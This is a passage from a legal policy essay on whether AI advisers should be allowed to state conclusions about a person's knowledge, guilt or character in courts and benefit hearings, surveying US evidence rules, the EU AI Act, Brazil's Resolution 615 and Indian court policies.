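French judges have made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on secrecy. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, examined possible uses of AI and accepted none as an aid to decision. According to *La transformation numérique de la justice* (2025), it wanted to preserve the judge's office in full and avoid dependence on the tools. Tamez and Symons, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, similarly hold that judicial office has a dignity of its own, which can diminish, unlike that of a human being. On this view, a judge who routinely accepts good advice may wrong none of the parties and still lose the habit of deciding. The bail trials couldn't have detected this loss, because they counted the judges' decisions and couldn't observe how the judges reached them.

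### Only a record of what others decided?

The House committee's reason for the 1984 rule was that nobody has expertise in the moral part of a verdict. By the same argument, training an AI system on thousands of judgments gives it information about what other people decided, but not expertise in what is right.

Goldstein argues that, for psychiatrists, the law has usually settled the moral question already. In his example, a woman stabbed someone to death believing that she was "Jezreel, Lord God Woman" and bound only by her own rules, but she knew that society condemned what she was doing. If the legal test is whether she knew that, she is responsible, and a psychiatrist can say so without holding any moral view. If the test were based on her own standards, the same clinical findings would support the opposite conclusion.

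The committee's reason doesn't apply to the statement "she knew" either, since what Ms Hale knew is a question of fact. It does apply to "she deserves the heavier penalty" and to words in the definitions that call for a value judgment, such as a "gross" departure from how a reasonable person would behave.

The objection that AI has only a record also underestimates current systems. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tested how language models judge whether someone has broken a rule, and found results that memorisation alone would not explain. It concluded that "some genuine conceptual competence seems to be at play", and models have improved since. This casts doubt on lawyers' earlier assumption that a machine could not notice a new but plainly relevant feature of a case.

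Applying a rule and finding out what happened are different skills, and published judgments are poor material for learning the second. According to the French study, a model learns only from the final decision, not from the hearing, the exchange of arguments or the way the file grew. A psychiatrist, by contrast, has at least met the defendant. Because thin lower-court rulings outnumber leading judgments, the model may also give the thin rulings too much weight. If hearing officers tend to take absence from a hearing as a sign of guilt, a model that learns from their rulings will learn to do the same.

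American judges have begun asking chatbots about meaning and common knowledge. In an animal-cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl asked one whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can reliably supply it.

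The two assumptions fail on different questions. Ms Hale either knew that her figures were false or she did not, so there is a correct answer, but perhaps no model can find it. There may be no single answer to how much she is to blame. Sensible officials can disagree about whether overdue rent should soften a penalty, and a system that returns one confident paragraph hides their disagreement. Posner and Saran add that judges differ in philosophy in a way GPT may not be able to replicate, and that today's social consensus may not last. Past judgments would be a poor guide to blame after such a change.

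### When every court has the same adviser

The Senate committee wanted to end the spectacle of experts contradicting each other. Having every court consult one AI would end it, and the result would resemble the single expert opinion that Learned Hand wanted juries to receive in 1901. But when two psychiatrists disagree, the jury at least learns that the question is open. An official who consults one assistant gets no such warning, even when the same assistant would have answered differently an hour later.

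A shared adviser also repeats its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 honest claimants each deal with a benefits agency, a housing office and a tax office, and each body wrongly accuses one honest person in ten. The three bodies might make their mistakes independently, or they might all follow the same system, which makes the same mistake about the same person every time.

| Of 1,000 honest claimants | Independent mistakes | One shared system |
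|---|---|---|
| Total false accusations | 300 | 300 |
| Accused by at least one body | 271 | 100 |
| Accused by all three | 1 | 100 |
| Still found guilty by one body after an appeal with the same error rate | 10 | 100 |

The shared system makes no more false accusations, but it concentrates them on fewer people. Each of those people faces three accusations that seem to confirm one another, and an appeal is useless if the second official asks the same system. Real cases would fall between the two columns, because human officials also share prejudices and a model's answers vary from run to run.

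Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend the use of one algorithm across a whole field. Critics had warned that people rejected by a shared hiring program would never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share a program. That reply doesn't apply to courts, because the number of acquittals isn't fixed.

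Another of their points does apply to machines. Bias may be easier to find and remove when all outcomes depend on a single program. Michigan could re-examine its automated fraud findings together, which it could hardly have done if 40,000 officials had each made one mistake for their own reasons. But the review came only after people had lost their tax refunds, so this advantage depends on someone checking the program's findings.

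*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) strengthens the worry with a comparison to road traffic. The fastest route for one driver can become slow when everyone takes it, and a more accurate algorithm might similarly lower the overall quality of decisions if every court relied on it. The comparison is loose, because courts mostly don't get in each other's way as drivers do, but they do influence each other through precedent. If one system helps to write this year's rulings and next year's system learns from them, an early mistake could become settled practice. The Cour de cassation feared something similar when it warned of a freezing of case law.

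Courts could try using several systems. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a varied set of algorithms has an advantage over a single one of the same quality, since independent errors tend to cancel. They suggest that one program built from many could capture that advantage, but doubt whether this is feasible. The advantage also depends on the errors being independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13%. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even if different companies had built them.

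These were exam questions, and on a yes-or-no question such as whether Ms Hale knew, two wrong answers always match. For that kind of question, it would matter whether different models are wrong about the same people, which the 60% figure doesn't measure. But Kim and colleagues also had some models mark other models' answers, and found that a marker overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. An agency that used a second model to check the first could expect to be reassured too often.

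### One of a crowd

Loomis complained that his risk score described a group. The same complaint about a language model would be that its statement "she knowingly lied" is a generalisation about people in similar stories, phrased as a fact about Ms Hale.

The objection can't only be that a machine relies on general beliefs about people, because everyone who judges relies on them. A hearing officer who infers that someone probably read a form because they signed it is relying on what people usually do. A language model's judgment may also reflect more about the individual than a score does, because the model can read Ms Hale's own explanation.

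A better test is whether the answer changes with relevant facts about her and not with irrelevant ones. A good adviser should be more suspicious if her four figures had matched nothing on her payslips, but its answer should not change if only her ethnicity or schooling were different. In the experiments on Chinese criminal cases, irrelevant details of this kind did change the sentences that models proposed. A model can therefore read a person's whole file and still treat her as a member of a group.

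Since *Diaz*, an expert at an American criminal trial may say whether most drug couriers know what they are carrying, but not whether the defendant knew. This would be an odd rule if group reasoning were the chief danger, because it allows the statement about the group. It makes more sense as a requirement to show the step from the group to the person. If Ms Hale is told that "most claimants with this pattern knew", she can explain why she is unlike the others. She cannot respond that way to "she knew", and when that sentence comes from a model, even the hearing officer may be unable to tell what generalisation lies behind it.

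### Someone who could stand in the dock

A newer argument has no counterpart in the debate over psychiatrists. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, which gives her work a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes the verdict an act of self-rule. They count this reversibility among the best reasons for keeping criminal juries. An AI can't go to prison or lose its food benefits, so they conclude, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. A favourable reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new work, takes them to mean that some kinds of robotic judging simply should not occur.

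Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, say that their argument does not depend on accuracy and would stand even if machines became demonstrably better than people by every utilitarian measure. They also claim that a humane legal system needs mercy, that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. A program could recommend a lighter penalty as often as a kind judge does, but their point is presumably that this would not be mercy, because mercy has to come from someone who could have needed it.

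Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable for what it achieves. Democracy needs the requirement while all judges are human, because a judge who is exempt from the law is a danger. An AI judge might achieve the same ends by other means, and the requirement would then have lost its purpose. Ebrahimi Afrouzi nonetheless went on to offer a new argument against AI judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024).

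The answer depends largely on whether being judged by one's equals matters for its own sake. When a machine's correct finding causes someone to lose her benefits for a year, people's intuitions differ on whether she has suffered an indignity, and neither side has an argument that should move the other very far. The ideal of judgment by equals requires that the same law bind a hearing officer, however unlikely she is to break it, so it is no objection that a salaried officer will probably never apply for food benefits.

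The argument has limited bearing on advisory AI in any case. If the hearing officer decides, the requirement that the decision be made by someone who could stand in the dock is met. It is breached in substance only if she adopts the assistant's conclusion without thinking, so the argument is as strong as the evidence that officials defer. The point about mercy also applies unevenly. An official deciding whether Ms Hale knew has no room for mercy, because that is a question of fact. Mercy becomes possible when someone chooses the penalty or decides whether to prosecute, which makes an AI's view on culpability more objectionable than its view on knowledge. The argument does not count against a machine that concludes someone made an honest mistake, because that conclusion condemns nobody.

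Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine AI judges being acceptable in a democracy, but they would make one exception for low-stakes disputes that depend on applying rules mechanically. An AI could decide these, with human judges reviewing the results much as they now review government agencies' decisions. Ms Hale's case is small, but it isn't mechanical. An agency could make it look mechanical by adopting a rule that treats a mismatch as a lie.

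### Hiding the conclusion

Critics of the expert rule objected instead that it hides the expert's opinion without removing its influence. Rogers and Ewing considered the ban a cosmetic fix that repeated worries from the 1840s. They thought that, given the research available in 1989, the arguments for it rested more on emotion and speculation than on findings. They preferred more practical reforms, such as standard methods of evaluation, higher qualifications for experts and more control by the judge.

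Slovenko argues in *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* that the rule puts form of expression above substance. In one of his cases, a man named Kristiansen failed to report to the halfway house where he was serving time and blamed his cocaine addiction. The defence asked its expert whether such an illness *would* affect a person's ability to appreciate that his acts were wrong. The trial judge blocked the question because of the word "would", but the appeals court ruled it proper. Another appeals court said the rule merely "changes the style of question and answer".

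Goldstein points out that psychiatrists often give conclusions on legal questions. They advise on whether someone is fit to stand trial, is totally disabled under the Social Security rules, or was able to make a valid will, and nobody objects that they are not lawyers. He came to think that they can often answer the ultimate question about insanity too. The only reason for silence that he thought might be sound was to protect psychiatry's reputation.

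The complaint about concealment is more serious with AI. A lawyer can ask a psychiatrist which facts she relied on and why she left others out. When an assistant summarises a file, its slant shows in the order of the facts, in what it omits, and in a choice between "concealed" and "did not report". If the summary also says "she knowingly lied", the hearing officer at least knows to read the rest with that slant in mind. If a designer removes only that sentence, the rest of the summary is just as slanted, but the officer no longer has that warning.

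There is some evidence that conclusions still matter, at least to judges. The bail trials could not separate the effect of a score from that of the accompanying recommendation, but the economist Albright found a case in which the use of recommendations changed while the predictions that bail judges received stayed the same. Lenient recommendations raised the use of lenient bail by 50%, which is equivalent to a rise from 20 defendants in 100 to 30. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* explains that a recommendation, unlike a prediction, maps the forecast to an action. Albright's explanation for the effect is that a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime suffers less for the mistake when the official advice was to release him.

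This may be why Fulero and Finkel's mock jurors behaved differently, voting the same way whether or not the expert stated a conclusion. Jurors give no reasons and their careers don't depend on the verdict, while a judge or hearing officer may have to explain a mistake. An assistant's statement that Ms Hale lied can affect the judge even if she doesn't believe it. If she rules for Ms Hale and turns out to be wrong, the file will contain a document that contradicted her. Deleting the conclusion removes that pressure. However, Albright studied bail recommendations, not findings about anyone's state of mind.

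### Opinions that would help the defence

The recommendations in Albright's study moved judges towards leniency, so a ban would have kept some people in jail or made their release more expensive. Bans on human experts have also worked against defendants. In *United States v. Valverde* (1988), prosecutors charged a prisoner with offering bribes to deputy sheriffs. An expert on prisons was ready to testify that the recorded conversations were "consistent with" joking between prisoners and guards. The judge excluded the opinion, the jury convicted, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction. Another court, however, allowed an expert to say that a defendant's behaviour was "consistent with" knowing that he was doing wrong.

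The loss could be greater with AI, because most people in Ms Hale's position have no expert to help them. A claimant without a lawyer might get her only outside help from a program that notices that $1,450 is her take-home pay and concludes that she probably misread the form. In criminal trials, defendants also need less from an opinion than prosecutors do, because a reasonable doubt is enough to acquit. An adviser too unreliable to support a conviction might therefore still properly contribute to an acquittal.

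That suggests a one-way rule, under which a system may report that a person probably did not know but never that she did. Such a rule would be hard to keep one-way. Suppose a system assesses 100 accused claimants, half of them honest, and clears 40 of the 50 honest ones and 5 of the 50 who lied. Of the 55 it does not comment on, 45 lied. A hearing officer who knows how the system works can therefore infer an 82% chance of guilt when it makes no report, so its silence works as an accusation. Silence would reveal less if the system gave its opinion only when a claimant asked for one and chose to submit it, since some honest claimants would never ask, though officials might still wonder why a claimant had not.

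### How people judge the fairness of it

Goldstein's surviving reason was about public confidence. Applied to AI, the argument would be that people will stop trusting courts that accept a machine's judgment of guilt. Several relevant experiments give this little support.

People rate a decision by a machine alone as less fair than one by a human. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found this gap in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, though in some circumstances people saw a robot court as no less fair than a human judge. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), is a larger follow-up. In two online experiments with 7,651 participants, people read about a sentencing, bail or arbitration decision and rated how fair the procedure was. They read that the decision was made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation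 and kept the final say. The researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief.

The human reviewer closed the gap completely, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed. A minimal review did as well as a careful one. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Hermstrüwer, 2026), a talk on the same project, reported that Black participants rated the mixed procedure as less fair than White participants did. The published summaries don't explain why, but an obvious possible reason is greater experience of biased policing and sentencing. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller experiment with 264 people, also found that participants rated mixed decisions much like human ones.

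This result supports opponents of a bar. If the public accepts officials who consult a machine, courts can use one without losing their authority, and Goldstein's last reason for silence no longer applies. But the result is also a reason to worry about official use of advice that nobody checks. Participants gave officials as much credit for glancing at the machine's recommendation as for scrutinizing it, so a court could adopt every conclusion its software produced without losing public trust, and complaints would not expose the practice. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing". The participants also had nothing at stake, and they rated decisions on bail, sentencing and arbitration. A claimant who learns that software labelled her a liar may feel differently.

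Written reasons have a similar effect. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found that reasons tailored to the individual raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, largely closing the gap between them. Michigan's notices gave no reason for concluding that a claimant had acted deliberately, but a current model could write a fluent, personal one for each notice. If the paper's finding holds, claimants would probably have thought the process fairer, even though the evidence that they had lied would have been no better.

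## What do present rules forbid AI to say?

In late 2026, few rules forbid AI to state a particular conclusion. Most allow any conclusion, provided that a human then makes the decision. Most people also seem content with a machine's advice as long as a human official has the last word, so public complaint is unlikely to keep an AI's conclusions about guilt out of hearings, and any limit would have to come from rules.

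### The gap in American evidence law

At Ms Hale's criminal trial, Rule 704(b) would stop a human expert from telling the jury that Ms Hale knew her figures were false. But the rule binds "an expert witness", and the Federal Rules of Evidence assume that a witness is a person who can take an oath. The rule would still apply to an expert who repeated a program's conclusion as her own. It is much less clear that the rule would apply to a police officer who testified that he had given the four forms to a chatbot, which answered that Ms Hale knew her figures were false. The officer would not be testifying as an expert or giving his own opinion, and the chatbot is not a witness.

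*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a victim or an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from reporting what another person told them, but it covers only statements by persons. Bellin would extend it to statements by AI.

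That change would not exclude every such statement, because the hearsay rule has many exceptions. A chatbot's answer to one officer's question would probably fit none of them. Reports from an agency's fraud program that routinely assesses every claimant would have a better chance, because the exception for business records covers opinions as well as facts. Bellin's remedy might therefore exclude the chatbot's answer but still allow the program's reports, unless the judge found the program untrustworthy.

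Judges can already exclude such testimony when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, and some would no doubt treat the officer's account as disguised expert opinion. But judges would decide this case by case, whereas Rule 704(b) gives them no discretion.

The rule against character evidence, Rule 404, has no such gap, because it applies whatever the source of the evidence. A program's output that Ms Hale is dishonest is inadmissible to prove that she lied on the forms, just as a neighbour's opinion would be.

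### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It was meant to stop parties from avoiding the reliability test for expert testimony by offering a machine's output without an expert. A draft that Law360 printed covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would have governed the same opinion from a human. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702(a) to (d), which meant it had to help the trier of fact, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The draft exempted the output of basic scientific instruments.

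The proposal did not carry over the ban in Rule 704(b). A human expert may not tell a criminal jury that Ms Hale knew, but under Rule 707 a machine's opinion on the same point could be admitted if the prosecutor showed the machine was reliable. That would be hard to show. In a note to a later draft, the committee responsible for the rule would have judges ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and nobody has a group of past claimants whose thoughts are known with enough certainty to test it against. Still, a judge might accept agreement with earlier rulings as validation.

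The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) scheduled hearings on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for January 15 and 29, 2026, and received more than 70 written comments. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the rule timely, and Furman reports that they told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also supported the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

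The Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered machine-generated evidence and that the proposed Rule 707 addressed a speculative future need, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Rule 707 would add little if Rule 702 already applied, but the committee thought it far from clear that Rule 702 applies when the only witness is a technician who pressed a button. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, applauded the goal but argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule on how to offer AI output without an expert can look like an invitation to do so, though the committee disclaims that purpose in its note.

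Most commenters also found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Others disliked the reliance on Rule 702, and one submission in the hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) urged the committee to write standards specifically for machine opinions, so that readers would not have to adapt vocabulary meant for human experts.

### The redraft of May 2026

The committee's new version covers "a product of artificial intelligence" and sets out the four reliability requirements in full. It requires reasonable notice to the other side. A party would also ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

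The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that humans have set. Michigan's MiDAS seems to qualify, although the companies behind it insisted it used no AI.

Even with the requirement for an expert, a jury might hear the machine's conclusion without any human opinion. The expert's job is to satisfy the judge that the output is reliable, and the committee accepts in its note that a party could then offer the output at trial without the expert. There would then be no witness for Rule 704(b) to restrict or for Ms Hale's lawyer to cross-examine. The committee suggests that an opponent might instead show that the system has contradicted itself, which her lawyer could do by asking it the same question twenty times. The committee also wants judges to consider warning jurors that machine output can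 be wrong, although the experiments on limiting instructions give only modest reason to think such warnings work.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the redraft for another round of comment. It wanted technology experts and lawyers to examine the redraft first and help decide whether any new rule was necessary. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

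LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gave October 15 as the date of the autumn meeting. Before the meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which speaks for corporate defendants, again raised the question of necessity in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bellin's abstract, from the same month as the meeting, describes the proposal as not having survived public comment, which is true of the version published in 2025. The redraft was still formally under study, though Law360 described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Bellin adds that the states have not reached a consensus either.

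### When the judge asks in private

If adopted, Rule 707 would not affect a judge who consults an AI assistant privately, because rules of evidence govern what the parties offer as evidence. Guidance for judges covers private use, but most of it is about who makes the decision, not what the judge may ask.

In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent the federal courts interim guidance on AI, which its director, Robert Conrad, described in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that October. The guidance cautions judges and staff against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, and recommends that they check whatever AI produces. A judge who asks an assistant whether a defendant lied and then makes up her own mind has arguably not delegated a core judicial function. The guidance also does not bind Ms Hale's hearing officer, who works for a benefits agency.

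State courts are still writing their rules. The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced on November 24 that a new 18-member standing committee would develop safeguards and ethical standards for AI in its courts. The announcement does not specify any conclusions that AI should be barred from stating.

The English guidance mentioned earlier is firmer about quality. It advises against using public chatbots for legal analysis because their reasoning is unconvincing, but says AI may be useful for summarising long texts. Judges remain personally responsible for what they issue in their own names, and have no general duty to tell the parties about preparatory work. The advice against legal analysis becomes less persuasive as chatbots improve. By late 2026, "unconvincing" was already a doubtful description of the best models' reasoning, and little else in the guidance would stop a judge who thinks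 an assistant reasons well from asking it what a claimant knew.

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that bars AI from deciding cases in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI results only as reference, may decline to use them, and bear the responsibility, but the court was not trying to discourage AI. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani assistant of that name, describes Chinese software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments. A draft judgment that convicts someone of a crime of intent has to include a finding of intent. The opinion allows software to draft that finding as long as a judge treats it as a suggestion.

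### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act comes closer to forbidding a conclusion. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance their reliability, behaviour or finances. The ban has applied since February 2025 to both the companies that supply such systems and the bodies that use them.

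The article exempts systems that support a human's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Suppose Ms Hale lived in the EU and the agency's software rated her a likely fraudster because of her age, neighbourhood and number of children. The ban would probably apply, assuming the fraud is a crime there. It would probably not apply if an investigator had already found the payroll mismatch and used the software to help assess it.

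Whether the ban applies depends mainly on what the system bases its judgment on. It does not cover an assistant that reads the four forms and the payslips and reports that "she knowingly lied", although that statement would harm her more than a risk score. The word "solely" narrows the ban further, so a score like the one in the Loomis case, which rests mostly on criminal history, would probably fall outside it.

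Systems outside the ban may still be "high-risk", which makes them lawful but subject to extra duties. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts, systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, and some systems that the police use to assess the risk of offending. An assistant that gives its view of Ms Hale's state of mind would fall under the first or second of these, depending on whether the hearing officer counts as a judicial authority.

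The suppliers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs and design it so that a human can oversee it and disregard its output. The Act expressly requires that overseers be able to keep automation bias in mind. A body that uses a listed system to help make decisions about people must tell them so, and anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Ms Hale would therefore learn that a machine had been involved and could contest what it had reported, but the Act would not stop the machine from reporting that she lied.

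Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. The supplier initially decides whether the exemption applies and must document that decision. Putting the pages of Ms Hale's file in date order is plainly preparatory. An agency that buys a tool to summarise the file could consider that equally preparatory, even if the wording of the summaries already amounts to a judgment of her.

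Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends on what its supplier intended it for, and the supplier of a general chatbot does not intend it for judging benefit claims. The Act tries to deal with this by treating anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use as its supplier, with all of a supplier's duties. On a literal reading, this might include a hearing officer who pastes a file into a chatbot, but a regulator seems unlikely to ask her for technical documentation.

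The high-risk duties do not yet apply to these systems. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as machinery, the duties now begin on August 2, 2028. The amendment did not postpone the ban in Article 5(1)(d).

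### Brazil

Brazilian judges each close more than 2,000 cases a year on average, or about 8.6 every working day, according to Ferrari and colleagues. Many were using chatbots before there were any rules on their use. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises the courts, responded with *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which took effect that July, 120 days after publication. Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge, helped to draft it.

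Article 10 of the resolution forbids courts to develop or use certain systems. One banned type evaluates people's personality traits, characteristics or behaviour to assess or predict crime or reoffending in the reasoning of a judicial decision. This ban is broader than the EU's because it omits the word "solely" and includes behaviour. It seems to cover a score built on past arrests. Another banned type classifies or ranks people by behaviour, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. A program that marked Ms Hale as an unreliable witness because of her debts would be banned.

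The resolution treats intent differently. An annex lists high-risk but lawful uses, including weighing evidence, interpreting facts as crimes, and reaching conclusive judgments on how the law applies to specific facts. Concluding that "she knowingly lied" would be one of these uses. A court that wants such a system must assess its impact, publish the conclusions, and keep auditing and monitoring it. Under the same annex, analytical tools that morally evaluate evidence or people's profiles and conduct are not low-risk, so a view on how much Ms Hale is to blame could not count as routine support.

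Brazilian judges may not use private chatbots, or others from outside the judiciary, for any high-risk purpose. So a judge may not ask a commercial assistant on her own subscription whether a claimant's conduct amounts to fraud, but she may ask a system that her court has approved for that use. Restricting who controls and checks the tool is a sensible way to deal with unreliability, but it does nothing to stop judges deferring to the AI, since they may well trust an approved system more.

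Ferrari and colleagues read the resolution more strictly. They argue that a judge may neither let generative AI decide a case nor ask it how the case should be decided. Ferrari took part in drafting the resolution, which gives that reading some weight, but the text bans only *autonomous* decision-making without the judge's guidance, verification and review. The annex also regulates tools that produce conclusions, which would hardly be necessary if judges could never ask for one.

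Some safeguards are also weaker than they look. A judge need not disclose in a ruling that generative AI helped write it, though the court's internal system must log its use. The CNJ's committee monitors breaches and can report them to the competent body, but it cannot discipline anyone itself. Ferrari and colleagues point out that the CNJ has no authority over Brazil's Supreme Court.

### Kerala and Gujarat

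In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala issued a policy for the state's district courts. Clause 4.6 prohibits the use of AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment", according to SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025). Dhanam's *No AI in judgments* reports that the policy also covers court staff, interns and law clerks. Indian judges had already begun to experiment with AI on their own, and the High Court of Punjab and Haryana caused a controversy by using ChatGPT while deciding a bail plea.

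Both what Ms Hale knew and the amount she owes would be findings, so the Kerala ban is wider than Rule 704(b), which covers only the mental element. But the words "arrive at" leave some doubt, because a judge who reads an AI's view, thinks it over and reaches the same view might say that she arrived at it herself.

The High Court of Gujarat, which followed Kerala, closed that loophole. Its policy, which TaxGuru reproduces, prohibits using AI to "arrive at, determine, or substantially influence" any finding of fact or law, and bars it from decisions on bail and sentencing. It also forbids using AI to assess credibility, sort evidence or summarise testimony, so the ban extends well beyond conclusions about guilt to tasks that Brazil mostly treats as low-risk. The court's stated reason is that adjudication belongs exclusively to the human mind, a reason that would apply however accurate AI became.

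A ban as broad as Gujarat's protects against slanted summaries as well as blunt conclusions, but it also denies overloaded judges help they might use well. The policy is not entirely consistent, since one clause lets judges use AI to outline a judgment while another prohibits "judgment preparation". The prohibition prevails because it applies despite anything else in the policy.

Both Indian policies bind judges and court staff, but not the parties. A prosecutor in Kerala could offer a program's opinion of what the accused knew without breaking the policy, but would still have to satisfy the ordinary law of evidence. Rule 704(b), by contrast, does not bind judges.

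### The rules side by side

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. They single out character most often, although the only character judgment the EU ban covers is a prediction of crime. Only Rule 704(b) singles out intent, and its wording does not clearly apply to a machine. No rule is aimed at culpability alone, but the two Indian policies cover it along with everything else a judge decides.

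| Rule | Who is bound | Forbidden output | Kind of limit | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 704(b) | Expert witnesses in federal criminal trials | Intent and other mental elements | Bans a conclusion | Yes |
| US Rule 404 | Parties offering evidence in federal trials | Character, as proof of conduct | Bans one use of a conclusion | Yes |
| US Rule 707, redraft | Parties offering AI output without an expert | None by subject | Requires proof of reliability | No |
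| US interim guidance | Federal judges and staff | None by subject | Advises that a human decide | Yes, as guidance |
| English judicial guidance | Judges, clerks and advisers | None by subject | Advises against AI legal analysis; judge remains responsible | Yes, as guidance |
| China's 2022 opinion | Courts | None, if a judge decides | Requires a human to decide | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Suppliers and users of AI | Crime predictions based solely on profiling or personality | Bans a conclusion drawn from certain data | Yes |
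| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of AI | None by subject | Requires human oversight | From December 2027 for courts and benefits |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | All courts except the Supreme Court | Character, when used to predict crime or judge claims and testimony; intent and verdict, if from an outside chatbot | Bans some conclusions; otherwise requires a human to decide | Yes |
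| Kerala policy | District judges and staff | Intent, culpability and verdict, as findings or orders | Bans AI from the decision | Yes |
| Gujarat policy | Judges and court staff | Intent, credibility, culpability and verdict | Bans AI from the decision and from handling evidence | Yes |

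## Could a bar be made to work, and what could replace it?

No rule in force would clearly stop an assistant from telling Ms Hale's hearing officer that she knew her figures were false. A legislature would have to write a new rule to stop it, and much would depend on the wording. If the rule bound the agency that supplies the assistant, it could forbid certain words, any statement that settles the question, or any inference about the claimant.

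### Three ways to write it

A word ban would stop the system from producing "intended", "knew" or "guilty" in any form. Courts have sometimes read Rule 704(b) almost this narrowly. Buchanan cites a 1993 decision that an expert testifying about intent breaks the rule only by using the word "intended", and a 1992 decision that treated a psychiatrist's use of "insane" as merely a diagnosis. A few lines of code could enforce a word ban, but the assistant could still write that Ms Hale lied about her pay. The code would also delete harmless sentences, such as a correct statement of the legal test ("the agency must prove that she knew").

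The Ninth Circuit's necessity test for experts, applied to software, would forbid any output from which it necessarily follows that Ms Hale did or did not know. Because the test depends on meaning, it catches "she lied about her pay", but it can also exclude the best evidence. Suppose Ms Hale had written to a colleague, "I know they want it before tax, but I'm putting the lower figure." An assistant that obeyed the rule could not quote that message, the most important document in the file. It would also have to omit a hospital record proving that her brother had filled in the forms without her. An exception for quotations would solve this, although the assistant would still choose what to quote.

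An inference ban would forbid any inference about her mind or character. It is the only one of the three that blocks "she understood the form". However, the assistant could report that her figures match her take-home pay but not that the match suggests a misreading, which is the point an overworked official is most likely to miss. The ban could also rule out everyday summaries such as "she refused to answer" and "she overlooked the second page", since both describe her state of mind.

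| Output | Word ban | Necessity test | Inference ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She lied about her pay." | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| "She understood the form." | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| "Most claimants with this pattern were cheating." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
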